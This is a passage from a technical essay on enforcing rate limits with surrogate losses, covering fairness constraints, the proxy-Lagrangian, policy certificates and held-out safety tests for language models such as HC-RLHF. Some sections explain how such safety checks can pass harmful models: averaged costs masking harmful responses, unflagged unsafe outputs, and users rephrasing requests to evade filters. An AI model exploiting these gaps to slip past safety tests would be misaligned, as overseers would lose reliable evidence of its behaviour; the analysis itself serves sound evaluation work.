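Nemirovski and Shapiro nevertheless spend most of their paper on the exponential. The expected hinge can be hard to compute exactly even when g is a sum of independent random terms, whereas the expected exponential of such a sum is a product of expectations, one for each term. This advantage matters less to a developer who estimates averages from samples.

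When the limit is very low, the mean of the worst runs is also hard to estimate from samples. For a 0.1% limit, the worst 0.1% of 100,000 runs is only 100 runs, and a few extreme ones can dominate their mean. According to Stanford's lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization*, a 99.9% confidence level is meaningless unless one is sure about the tails of the distribution.

Another approach avoids surrogates by requiring g ≤ 0 on every run in a large sample. Nemirovski and Shapiro quote a sample size that is enough to keep true violations under the limit when g is convex in the parameters. With a 1% limit, 200 parameters and 99% confidence, it is 285,063 runs. The sample size grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so it would be very large for a modern network even if g were convex.

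### The sigmoid's factor of two

The sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−g)) dominates the indicator only when doubled, so the bound becomes

P(g > 0) ≤ 2·E[1/(1 + exp(−g))].

To guarantee a violation rate of at most 5%, the developer has to keep the average sigmoid at or below 2.5%, which is half the limit. Dividing the limit by less than two would not guarantee this. For example, if ten of 100 runs are just above zero and the other ninety are far below it, the average sigmoid is about 5% but the violation rate is 10%.

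A safe run at −1 still adds 0.27 to the total, so 100 of them average 27% with no violations. Multiplying g by a sharpness w before applying the sigmoid reduces this. With w = 10, a run at −1 adds only 0.00005. A few severe violations can still pass the sharpened constraint, because no run can add more than 1. Suppose two runs are at +2 and 98 are at −1. Twice the average sigmoid is then 4%, which passes a 5% limit, but the mean of the worst five runs is +0.2, which fails the tail constraint.

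The drawback is again a weaker gradient. For a run at +2, the slope of the sigmoid is 0.105 when w = 1 and 0.00000002 when w = 10. Sharpening also leaves the factor of two in place, because the sigmoid equals one half at zero for every w.

### Smoothing the percentile

Engineers who solve chance-constrained problems face the same choice. Peña-Ordieres, Luedtke and Wächter note in *Solving Chance-Constrained Problems via a Smooth Sample-Based Nonlinear Approximation* (2019) that CVaR typically gives safe but suboptimal solutions, and that smoothed indicators can become very flat when the probability of a violation is near zero or one.

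The limit on the probability of a violation can instead be written as a limit on a percentile. Requiring at most 5% of outcomes to have g above zero is the same as requiring the 95th percentile of g to be at most zero. The percentile has the same units as g and keeps changing as g does, while the probability flattens out near 0 and 1 because it can't go beyond them.

In one example, g = x² − 2 + ξ, where ξ is a standard normal random variable, and the goal is to maximize x with a 5% limit on the probability of violation. At x = 3, the probability of a safe outcome is about 10⁻¹², and its slope is close to zero. The 95th percentile of g is x² − 2 + 1.64, which has a slope of 6 there. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues ran a commercial solver on both versions, starting from x = 3. The percentile version took six iterations with narrow bounds on x, wide bounds or none. The probability version took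 between 6 and 36 iterations with bounds and failed without them.

With real data, the developer has to estimate the percentile from a sample. Among 100 runs, the estimate is the 95th lowest value of g. As the parameters change, different runs take this position, which creates kinks and false local minima. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues smooth these by counting each run near the percentile as partly below it and partly above it. In their experiments, the solutions had better objective values than those from an exact search over the sample, varied less from sample to sample, and still met the limit on new data. However, a smoothed percentile can be lower than the true one, so unlike with a dominating surrogate, satisfying the constraint doesn't guarantee that the limit is met.

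### Limiting the misses of a filter

An operator might require a filter to miss at most 5% of unsafe outputs while raising as few false alarms as possible. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. Rigollet and Tong (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, studied this approach with a convex dominating surrogate and a finite sample.

Their filter is a weighted vote of M simple classifiers, each of which gives scores between −1 and 1. The developer computes the average surrogate loss on n unsafe examples and keeps it at or below

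α − κ/√n, where κ = 4√2·L·√(ln(2M/δ))

and L is the steepest slope of the surrogate. The subtracted term allows for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average on the sample is within κ/√n of the expected value for every possible vote at once. The expected surrogate loss is then at most α, and so is the true miss rate.

This safety allowance is large. With the hinge loss, 100 classifiers and δ = 5%, κ is about 16.3. For a 5% limit, the developer needs more than 106,000 unsafe examples before the tightened limit is positive. If only 0.1% of outputs are unsafe, the developer would have to collect over 106 million outputs. The bound covers the worst case, so a smaller sample may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

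Restricting scores to between −1 and 1 also limits which surrogates can satisfy the constraint. Rigollet and Tong list the hinge, logistic and exponential losses as examples. On this range, the exponential loss never falls below about 0.37 and the base-2 logistic loss never falls below 0.45, so neither can satisfy a 5% limit, although the theorem assumes that some vote does. The hinge loss can, but only if the average margin on unsafe outputs is at least 0.95, which requires a nearly unanimous vote. A steeper surrogate would relax this requirement, but it would have a larger L and therefore need more examples.

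Rigollet and Tong proved that their filter's surrogate loss on safe outputs, which stands in for its false alarm rate, approaches the lowest value possible under the surrogate constraint. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples of each kind. They leave open how much worse their filter is than the best filter under the true limit.

An example from Rigollet and Tong suggests that a surrogate constraint can cause noticeably more false alarms than the true limit. Suppose a filter combines the votes of two classifiers. One flags everything, and the other passes 5% of safe outputs and 5% of unsafe outputs and flags the rest. If the true limit on passing unsafe outputs is exactly 5%, the filter can use the second classifier alone, which raises false alarms on 95% of safe outputs. Under any lower limit, the filter has to flag everything, which raises the false-alarm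 rate to 100%. Rigollet and Tong take this as a reason to use a continuous surrogate, because its best achievable value changes gradually as the limit tightens. But in this example, a hinge constraint of 5% already prevents the second classifier from getting more than half of the vote, so the false-alarm rate is 100% even at the 5% limit.

### When large scores cancel

The best controlled tests of relaxed rate constraints come from fairness research, because researchers reported both the relaxed and the true values. The constraint usually requires two groups to receive positive decisions at the same rate. A chatbot operator might similarly want the model to refuse harmless requests equally often in two languages.

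Even if a surrogate gives an upper bound on each of two rates, the difference between the surrogates may not bound the difference between the rates. Keeping the rate in group A minus the rate in group B under a limit requires an upper bound on the first rate and a lower bound on the second, and using the same surrogate for both rates doesn't give the lower bound.

The simplest relaxation replaces the indicator with the score itself, so the constraint compares the two groups' mean scores. Suppose group A has scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and group B has scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Both means are zero, so the relaxed difference is zero, but 75% of group A and 50% of group B get a positive decision. One large negative score cancels three positive ones, as in the first set of robot runs. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives an example with the same true difference of 25 percentage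 points and a relaxed difference of zero. It also gives one where the true difference is zero and the relaxed difference is 0.5, so the constraint would reject a fair classifier.

The linear relaxation also does not depend on the decision threshold. Adding 2 to every score in the example leaves the two means equal, but 75% of group A and 100% of group B now get a positive decision. The advantage has moved from group A to group B, while the relaxed difference is unchanged. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, proved that this happens with any classifier that has an adjustable constant term.

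Lohaus and colleagues then tested a linear constraint proposed by Zafar and colleagues on six datasets, with the allowed difference set to zero. The tasks included recognizing a smile from other attributes of a celebrity photo (CelebA), predicting high income from census data (Adult and Dutch), predicting rearrest within two years (COMPAS) and predicting violent crime in US communities. The groups were men and women in CelebA, Adult and Dutch, and were based on race in COMPAS and the communities data. They used a linear model and one with a radial kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. The table gives average differences on test data over ten repetitions, before and after adding the constraint.

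| Dataset and model | Relaxed difference: before | Relaxed difference: after | True difference: before | True difference: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| CelebA, flexible | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Adult, linear | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Adult, flexible | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dutch, linear | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Dutch, flexible | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
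| COMPAS, linear | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS, flexible | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Communities, linear | 3.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Communities, flexible | 2.64 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

On CelebA with the linear model, the constraint removed 96% of the relaxed difference but only 16% of the true one. On Adult with the flexible model, the relaxed difference almost vanished, and the true one fell by a single percentage point. The linear model on Adult looks like a success, but it reached zero by giving everyone the same decision. (On the sixth dataset, German Credit, the true difference was only 0.05 without any constraint, so there was little to correct.)

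The constraint did worse with the flexible model on every dataset except CelebA. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible model can change a few people's scores a lot while leaving the others unchanged. Moving one person's score from −1 to −50 shifts the group's mean without changing any decision. In a separate test on Adult, tightening the limit had no effect on the true difference unless strong regularization kept the model simple.

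### Bounds on both sides

Zhang and colleagues tried to restore a guarantee. The share of group B with positive decisions is 1 minus the share with negative decisions, so the true difference is

P(f > 0 in group A) + P(f < 0 in group B) − 1.

Both rates now have a plus sign, so replacing each indicator with a hinge gives an upper bound on the difference. Replacing the indicators with min(f, 1) for group A and min(−f, 1) for group B gives a lower bound, because these functions never exceed the indicators. Both constraints are convex when the score is linear in the parameters.

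The two bounds are too far apart to enforce a useful limit. Let D be the difference between the groups' mean scores. The hinge max(0, 1 + f) is at least 1 + f, so the upper bound is at least D + 1. Since min(f, 1) is at most f, the lower bound is at most D − 1. The upper bound can therefore stay below τ while the lower bound stays above −τ only if τ is at least 1. Every classifier already meets that limit, because two rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points.

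Zhang and colleagues correct the bounds with an argument modeled on the ψ-transform, using d, the largest difference that any classifier could produce on the data. With the hinge, the correction moves each bound closer to zero difference by 1 − d, so the constraints become compatible when the limit τ is at least d, which every possible classifier already meets. They found that d was 0.967 for the Adult dataset and 0.516 for Dutch, far above the limit of 0.05 that they cite from British law on sex discrimination.

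Lohaus and colleagues found the same problem on artificial data. No linear classifier satisfied both corrected constraints at any shared limit up to 1.13, even though the true difference can never exceed 1. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues got smaller true differences than two earlier relaxations by tuning the limits. So the hinges helped reduce the true difference, but the guarantee can't have been the reason.

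### Bounded surrogates

If large scores cause the problem, a surrogate that levels off should help. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines the surrogate-fairness gap as the true difference minus the relaxed one. A single extreme score can make this gap arbitrarily large with a linear surrogate, whereas with a sigmoid each person contributes at most one half to the error in their group's total.

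Yao and colleagues first found extreme scores in 7.6% of the test cases in Adult, 5.1% in COMPAS and 0.8% in a dataset of bank marketing calls. Almost all of these scores were on the positive side. The researchers then trained linear classifiers with a penalty on the relaxed difference and compared several surrogates, including a sigmoid. They chose the sigmoid's sharpness w from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 based on its fairness on validation data. The table gives the true differences on test data.

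| Surrogate in the penalty | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.182 | 0.192 | 0.281 |
| Linear | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| Hinge | 0.051 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| Sigmoid | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Sharpened sigmoid | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.030 |

The sharpened sigmoid had the smallest difference on all three datasets, and its accuracy was at most one percentage point below that of the linear surrogate. Only the result on Adult is reasonably clear, since the standard deviations were 0.010 for the sharpened sigmoid and 0.020 for the linear surrogate. On the bank data they were 0.031 and 0.041, larger than the values in the table. One group in the bank data is 20 times as large as the other, so a test set with a quarter of the data contains only about 495 people from the smaller group. Sampling alone can then give the measured difference a standard deviation of up to 0.023, according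 to a formula that Yao and colleagues derive.

All the surrogates, even the linear one, removed at least two thirds of the true difference. The linear constraint did much worse on CelebA, which fits Lohaus and colleagues' finding that the outcome depends heavily on the dataset and the model.

Yao and colleagues also conclude that the true difference is at most ε/2 + γ if the relaxed difference is at most ε and every score is far enough from zero for the sigmoid to be within γ of the indicator. However, their proof uses a function that is symmetric about the origin, which the sigmoid isn't. If γ were zero, the true and relaxed differences would be equal, so the true difference could be as large as ε. The sigmoid changes each group's average by at most γ, so a valid bound is ε + 2γ. A larger w reduces γ but also weakens the gradient, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

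### Using the true count to set the surrogate

A developer can't differentiate the true difference but can easily measure it. Several repairs use this measurement to adjust the surrogate between rounds of training.

Yao and colleagues multiply one group's surrogate by a factor that makes the relaxed difference equal the true one for the current classifier. They then retrain, update the factor, and repeat until the factor settles. With the linear surrogate, this reduced the true difference on all three datasets, for example from 0.060 to 0.053 on Adult, but the reductions were small compared with the standard deviations. With the ordinary sigmoid, the method slightly increased the difference on two of the three datasets.

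Lohaus and colleagues go further with a method called SearchFair, which minimizes

training loss + λ·(relaxed difference) + β·(size of the parameters)².

The relaxed difference keeps its sign here, so a larger λ pushes decisions away from the group that had the advantage. That group keeps its advantage at λ = 0, but the other group usually has it at λ = 1. Lohaus and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the true difference changes continuously with λ, so if the advantage switches groups, the difference must pass through zero between the two values. SearchFair finds that point by repeatedly halving the interval, which Lohaus and colleagues did for ten rounds. In each round, it trains a classifier at the midpoint, counts the decisions in each group, and keeps the half where the true difference changes sign.

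The surrogate can therefore be inaccurate, as long as it can move the advantage from one group to the other. The count determines where to stop. The guarantee holds within sampling error, because the method counts decisions on a finite dataset. The table shows the results for the flexible model.

| Dataset | Relaxed difference | True difference | Error with SearchFair | Error without a constraint | Error when everyone gets the same decision |
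|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.38 | 0.01 | 17% | 15% | 48% |
| Adult | 0.02 | 0.01 | 24% | 18% | 24% |
| Dutch | 0.03 | 0.02 | 23% | 19% | 48% |
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.07 | 40% | 32% | 46% |
| Communities | 0.06 | 0.02 | 32% | 14% | 34% |

On CelebA, SearchFair nearly eliminated the true difference while leaving a relaxed difference of 0.38. A strict linear constraint would have rejected this classifier and accepted one with a true difference of 0.17. The theorem guarantees that the classifier is fair, but not that it is useful. Accuracy fell slightly on CelebA and moderately on Dutch. On Adult and Communities, the classifier was hardly more accurate than one that gives everyone the same decision, much as a chatbot can avoid all violations by refusing everything.

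The linear constraints also improved when Lohaus and colleagues used the true difference to choose the regularization strength and kernel width during cross-validation. They became about as fair as SearchFair on most datasets, but still failed on CelebA with the linear model. Lohaus and colleagues point out that when the parameters are chosen this way, it is unclear whether the relaxation or the selection made the classifier fair.

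SearchFair satisfies one requirement by adjusting one number, which it finds by repeatedly halving an interval. A developer with separate limits for several kinds of violation would have to adjust several numbers at once, and halving an interval doesn't work for that. In these experiments, only the method by Cotter and colleagues matched SearchFair's fairness. That method can handle many limits because it updates a separate weight for each one during training.

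## Can training follow a smooth proxy but enforce the true count?

Cotter and colleagues train the model on surrogates but use the true violation counts to set the penalty weight on each constraint. A developer needs each constraint's slope to update the model's parameters, and only a surrogate can provide it. Updating a penalty weight requires only the constraint's value, which a plain count provides.

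### Fixed and moving penalty weights

Developers often handle a limit by adding a fixed multiple of the constrained quantity to the training loss. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that this is the wrong default when a requirement must be met.

Their first objection is that there may be no suitable penalty weight c. Suppose the goal is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The best choice is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. But cos x + c·sin x is concave on this interval, so its minimum is at one of the ends. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit, and if c is above 1, it is at 0, where the limit is met but cos x is 1 instead of 0.87.

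Even when a suitable c exists, finding it can take many training runs, because c sets a trade-off rather than a limit. In one example, where a network had to drop half of its parameters, the search for c took seven full runs. Ramirez and colleagues also object that lowering c relaxes the requirement but looks like ordinary tuning, whereas anyone can see that a limit has changed from 5% to 8%.

The simplest constrained method they recommend is the Lagrangian method. It starts the constraint's weight in the loss at zero. After each training step, it raises the weight in proportion to how far the constrained quantity is over its limit, or lowers it in proportion to how far the quantity is under, but never below zero. They tested this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, trying the same 20 values as fixed penalty weights and as step sizes for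 updating the weight. Fifteen of the step sizes came within a percentage point of the target, but none of the fixed penalties did. The Lagrangian method reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty. The constrained quantity was also a smooth average, so the experiment didn't test limits on violation counts.

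Ramirez and colleagues accept that fixed penalties suit soft preferences and that a constraint met on training data can fail on new data. Penalty weights that change during training can also oscillate or diverge. In the cosine example, the plain Lagrangian method didn't converge, so they had to damp the weight updates to reach the right answer.

### The proxy-Lagrangian

If a surrogate replaces the count everywhere in the Lagrangian method, the penalty weight keeps growing until the surrogate meets the limit. Suppose a robot is allowed to break the speed limit on 5% of runs. It does so on only 3%, but its average hinge loss is 9%, so the method would keep making it more cautious. If the true count were used to update the weight, the weight would shrink, and training could concentrate on usefulness.

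Cotter and colleagues call their version the proxy-Lagrangian. For m limits, let rᵢ be the i-th true rate minus its limit, and let hᵢ be a smooth upper bound on rᵢ. The weights w₀, w₁, …, wₘ are nonnegative and sum to 1, with w₀ on the training objective f. The parameters are chosen to minimize

w₀·f + w₁·h₁ + … + wₘ·hₘ,

and the weights are chosen to maximize

w₁·r₁ + … + wₘ·rₘ.

Each round of training has four steps:

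1. Adjust the parameters to lower the first expression, using the surrogates' gradients.
2. Count the true violations to get each rᵢ.
3. Move weight toward the limits that the model breaks, or toward the objective if it breaks none.
4. Save the model.

An ordinary Lagrangian defines a zero-sum game, because the parameters minimize the same expression that the weights maximize. In the proxy-Lagrangian the two expressions differ, so the game is no longer zero-sum. In general, no efficient method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game, where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

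Cotter and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker equilibrium with two conditions. No single fixed model would have done much better against the weights used in training, and no consistent swap of those weights, such as moving all of the objective's weight to limit 3 in every round, would have raised the second expression by much.

The condition on swaps keeps the true rates under their limits. Weight on the objective adds nothing to the second expression, so moving that weight, w₀, to limit i would add w₀·rᵢ in each round. If no swap gains more than ε on average, the average of w₀·rᵢ is at most ε. If we then pick one of the saved models at random, with probability proportional to its w₀, its expected rᵢ is at most ε divided by the average w₀, and the surrogate doesn't appear in this bound.

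The guarantee for the objective is weaker. The expected objective is close to that of the best model that satisfies the surrogate limits, but that model may be much worse than the best one under the true limits. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a more useful model than hinge-only training.

For neural networks, the theorem also assumes a procedure that can nearly minimize the first expression in every round, which gradient descent may not do. Even with such a procedure, the general bound requires about a million rounds to bring ε down to 0.01 when there are ten limits.

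### Why the answer is a mixture of models

In the cosine example, choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half gives an average sin x of 0.5, which meets the limit. The average of cos x is also 0.5, well below the 0.87 of the best single choice. But half of the draws break the limit. The proxy-Lagrangian guarantee also covers only the average over random draws.

Training may save thousands of models, but a developer doesn't need to keep them all. Cotter and colleagues measure each model's objective and true rates, then use a linear program to find the probabilities of using each model that give the lowest average objective within the m limits. With T models, the program has T unknowns, so a corner solution satisfies at least T constraints with equality. One of these requires the probabilities to sum to 1, and at most m are the limits. Each of the others, at least T − m − 1 in total,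 sets a probability to zero, so at most m + 1 models are used.

For example, suppose one model has a violation rate of 2% and an error rate of 20%, and another has 10% and 12%. Under a 5% limit, the best mixture uses the second model three eighths of the time. Its violation rate is 5% and its error rate is 17%. A developer who deploys only one of the models has to accept either the 20% error rate or a violation rate twice the limit.

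A single model can be preferable to a mixture because mixtures take more memory, are harder to debug, and make random decisions that can seem unfair to the people they affect. To choose a single model, Cotter and colleagues rank the saved models once by error and once by worst violation, then take the model whose worse rank of the two is best. They have no guarantee for this choice.

### Did it beat hinge-only training?

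They compared the methods on three public datasets and four tasks from Google. The limits included a requirement to treat different groups similarly, a minimum detection rate in each country, and a cap on how many of an older model's correct answers a new model could lose. Each cell in the table gives the model's error rate on test data, followed by its largest violation of any limit, in percentage points. If the second number is negative, the model met every limit.

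| Task | No limits | Hinge only, last model | Hinge, mixture | Proxy-Lagrangian, mixture | Proxy-Lagrangian, single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.4%, 1.5 | 11.4%, −2.0 | 9.5%, −0.3 | 9.5%, 0.2 | 9.3%, −0.4 |
| Adult (income) | 14.3%, 5.6 | 15.5%, −2.5 | 14.4%, 0.3 | 14.3%, 5.6 | 14.4%, 1.5 |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 31.1%, 10.8 | 32.3%, 10.0 | 36.8%, 2.8 | 31.7%, 1.1 | 31.3%, 3.6 |
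| Matching business listings | 15.2%, 23.6 | 26.2%, 4.2 | 25.4%, 2.8 | 19.8%, 9.0 | 17.0%, 17.1 |
| Cutting off search results | 35.4%, 3.2 | 35.9%, 0.0 | 35.8%, 0.0 | 35.6%, −0.3 | 35.3%, −0.2 |
| Detecting map searches | 31.0%, 3.2 | 31.0%, 2.2 | 31.2%, 3.1 | 30.0%, 1.8 | 30.0%, 1.8 |
| Filtering search results | 27.6%, 32.3 | 36.3%, −2.4 | 33.7%, −0.1 | 32.4%, 1.3 | 31.9%, 1.6 |

The linear program uses true counts for both mixtures, so only the "last model" column relies on the hinge throughout. Hinge-only training went too far on bank marketing, where it produced a model that gave everyone the same answer, and it barely reduced the violation on COMPAS.

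On the training data, the proxy-Lagrangian mixture met the limits to within 0.1 points on six of the seven tasks, often with a much lower error rate than the hinge mixture. For business listings, its error rate was 17.5%, compared with 24.1% for the hinge mixture.

On new data, however, the mixture exceeded the limit in all six tasks where this was tested. The task of cutting off search results had no such test, because its limit applied to a fixed set of examples also used in training. A model that only just meets a limit on its training data has no room for sampling error, whereas hinge training often leaves some room because it is too strict. The violations were worst where the limits covered small groups, such as business listings in some countries.

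Cotter and colleagues call the practical advantage over hinge training inconclusive, but still recommend using true counts for the weights. They advise setting stricter limits than needed, especially with small datasets. They also found that a simpler update, which drops the protection against swaps and has no guarantee, usually worked about as well. It did worse at detecting map searches, with a higher error rate and a larger violation.

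### Following the violation probability itself

For a system that acts at random, a developer can instead use the score-function method. The formula that Chen and colleagues derived for the probability that a whole run stays safe is

slope of P(safe) = E[G·S],

where G is 1 if every step of the run was safe and 0 otherwise, and S is the sum of the slopes of the log-probabilities of the actions taken. The formula requires no model of the environment.

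Chen and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding five obstacles. They added the safety probability to the reward with a fixed weight, and larger weights led to safer behaviour and lower reward. One agent learned a safe route in 40,000 runs, but the slowest setting took two million. Learning can be slow partly because unsafe runs have G = 0 and contribute nothing to the estimate, and early in training most runs may be unsafe.

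Rare violations cause a different problem, a noisy estimate of the slope. Almost every run is safe and contributes its full S. But S averages to zero over all runs, safe and unsafe, so the slope is only −p times the average S of the unsafe runs, where p is the violation probability. If S is typically about as large as that average, the noise in one run is about 1/p times the slope. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the slope then requires averaging about 100/p² runs, or a million when p is 1%.

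Replacing G with G − 1 leaves the expected value unchanged, but only unsafe runs then contribute to the estimate. This reduces the number of runs needed to about 100/p, which is 10,000 when p is 1% and 100,000 when p is 0.1%. At either rate, the estimate depends on about 100 violations, and kinds of violation that didn't occur in the sample have no effect on it.

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, reduce the noise further by updating a running gradient estimate and periodically refreshing it with independent batches of runs. They prove that training gets close to a point where no small change to the parameters helps. A policy at such a point may still exceed the limit, so they test the trained policy before accepting it.

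### Checking a policy before running it

If a developer rejects every model that fails a reliable test, the surrogate only has to lead training to a model that passes, and doesn't have to guarantee anything itself.

*Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models* (Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts, 2017) presents an early version of this approach, intended to let a controller learn on a physical system with few accidents. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, to data from the system. It uses this model to predict the probability that a new policy stays safe at each time step, then multiplies these probabilities. The policy runs on the real system only if the product is above a threshold, such as 90%. Otherwise, the algorithm gives safety more weight and trains again. If a policy is safer than it needs to be, the algorithm reduces the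 weight.

In a simulation of two cars approaching a junction, this method had 30 collisions in 526 trials, or 6%. Training with a fixed safety weight and no check led to collisions in 85% of trials with a weight of 1, 4% with a weight of 10 and 11% with a weight of 20.

Polymenakos and colleagues then kept the check and varied the safety term used in training. They repeated the learning process 32 times with each term.

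| Safety term in training | Collisions per trial | Attempts that found no acceptable controller |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of staying safe | 3.7% | 0 of 32 |
| Smooth penalty near unsafe states | 1.9% | 0 of 32 |
| Logarithm of the probability | 2.4% | 4 of 32 |
| Sum of the probabilities at each step | 3.5% | 6 of 32 |

The collision rate stayed well under the permitted 10% with every term. The terms differed mainly in how often learning succeeded, as expected if the check enforces the limit and the surrogate only guides the search.

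This check relies on predictions, so if the learned model is wrong about the system, the predicted probability will be wrong too. Multiplying the probabilities also treats the time steps as independent. On a harder task with a simulated swimming robot, an average of one run in ten broke the limits, exactly the permitted rate.

### A test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses held-out data instead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to give responses that score well under a learned model of human preferences. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, scores helpfulness with one such model and harmfulness with a cost model, and requires the average cost to stay below a limit.

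HC-RLHF sets some prompts aside and trains on the others with a deliberately strict version of the limit. The trained model then answers the n held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. With a limit of zero, the model passes if

average cost + t·s/√n ≤ 0,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found". The probability of returning a model whose true average cost is over the limit is at most δ, provided that the sample average is close to normally distributed.

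With δ = 10%, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and none returned a model over the limit. Even if the trials were independent, zero failures in 30 would only rule out failure rates above about 10%, at 95% confidence. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would have stopped a model over the limit. Separately, they compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, the method it builds on, at five cost limits, but ran each comparison only once. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

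More importantly, the test limits the average cost, so safe responses can offset unsafe ones, as in the first set of robot runs. If 90% of responses have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of +10, the upper bound with 4,000 held-out prompts is about −0.73. The model passes even though the cost model rates one in ten of its responses as harmful.

The zero point of the cost scores is also arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on judgments of which of two responses is more harmful, and leave out the extra terms that Safe RLHF uses to separate harmful from harmless scores. Adding 5 to every score wouldn't change any comparison, so nothing in this training puts the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero.

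A developer could instead count the responses that the cost model flags, meaning those it scores above a chosen threshold, and put an upper bound on their share. If it flagged none of 4,000 responses, the share would be below about 0.075% with 95% confidence. But this only bounds how often the cost model flags a response. The true violation rate can be higher by the share of all responses that are unsafe but not flagged. If the cost model flags 1% of responses and another 3% are unsafe but not flagged, the true rate may be as high as 4%. Testing more responses with the same cost model doesn't reduce that error. To bound the true rate, the developer needs reliable labels for at least a random sample of the responses that the cost model doesn't flag.

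### Tests that can end without an answer

Lu and Yi limit the probability of a violation directly. In their setting, each action has a cost, and a run is a violation if its total cost, with later costs weighted less, exceeds a budget.

After training with the policy gradient described above, they run the policy on fresh data and accept it only if

observed violation rate + ρ/2 ≤ limit

for every limit, where ρ is a margin chosen in advance. Otherwise the result is "UNRESOLVED", which means that the test couldn't confirm the policy was safe. With one limit of 5%, a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the test takes about 74,000 runs and accepts an observed rate of up to 4.5%. At that confidence, it also accepts any policy with a true rate of 4% or less.

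This formula is wasteful for very low limits. With a limit of 0.1% and a margin of 0.05 points, it requires about 30 million runs. But about 3,000 runs with no violations are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%.

After an UNRESOLVED result, a developer will probably retrain and test again. Each test of an unsafe policy may have a 5% chance of accepting it. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of accepting at least one unsafe policy can reach 40%, even with new data each time. The developer therefore has to divide the permitted chance of error among the attempts.

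Lu and Yi also have a method that avoids testing each policy separately. It uses a table they call a Bellman distributional certificate, which gives the probability of going over budget for each combination of system state, remaining budget and time step. At the final step, the entry is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 if it hasn't. Working backwards, the method calculates each earlier entry by subtracting the action's cost from the remaining budget, then averaging the entries that could come next, weighted by their probabilities. It rounds budgets down and costs up, so rounding can only make a policy look less safe.

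In practice, the probabilities of moving between states have to be estimated from samples, so the method uses the worst values within a confidence range at each step. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, the table gives an upper limit on the violation probability of every policy it covers, including one chosen after looking at the data. This means the same samples can certify any number of policies. However, the method needs a finite list of states and a solver that can find the best certified policy.

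Lu and Yi tested the certificate on a simulated power network with a battery, where the probability of too much overload on the lines could be at most 15%. With 1,500 samples for each combination of state and action, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000 samples, it found the best policy in all 60. A comparison method that limits the average overload to 15% of the budget, a dominating surrogate for the true limit, returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. Even with the exact probabilities, its reward was 0.2% lower, so the surrogate's main drawback in this case was the extra data it needed rather than the lost reward.

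A test on sampled data only covers conditions like those sampled, whatever statistic it uses. Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee can weaken if harmful prompts become more common after deployment or if users rephrase requests to evade detection.

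## Do the guarantees survive an adversary who perturbs the inputs?

The tests and bounds so far assume that cases arrive at random, but someone trying to get past a filter looks for an input it gets wrong, often by making small changes to one it gets right. The upper limit from a dominating surrogate still holds against such an adversary, but no convex loss is calibrated in this setting.

### Counting the worst nearby input

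The adversarial 0-1 loss counts a case as an error if any allowed change to the input leads to the wrong decision. If the attacker can move an input x by a distance of at most ε, the loss is

max over all x′ within ε of x of I(y·f(x′) ≤ 0),

and its expected value is the adversarial error rate. The attacker is assumed to know both the detector and the true label. Leaving the input alone is also allowed, so the adversarial error rate is never below the ordinary one. If a detector is wrong on 5% of images and right on another 30% that a slight change would flip, its adversarial error rate is 35%.

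This loss has the same missing gradient as the ordinary count, and minimizing it is NP-hard for most model classes, as Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, point out. Developers therefore use adversarial training, which replaces the indicator with the worst value of an ordinary surrogate φ near x:

max over all x′ within ε of x of φ(y·f(x′)).

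Each training step first searches for the change to the input that raises this loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss at the changed input. If φ never increases as the margin grows, the worst-case loss is φ evaluated at the smallest margin the adversary can produce.

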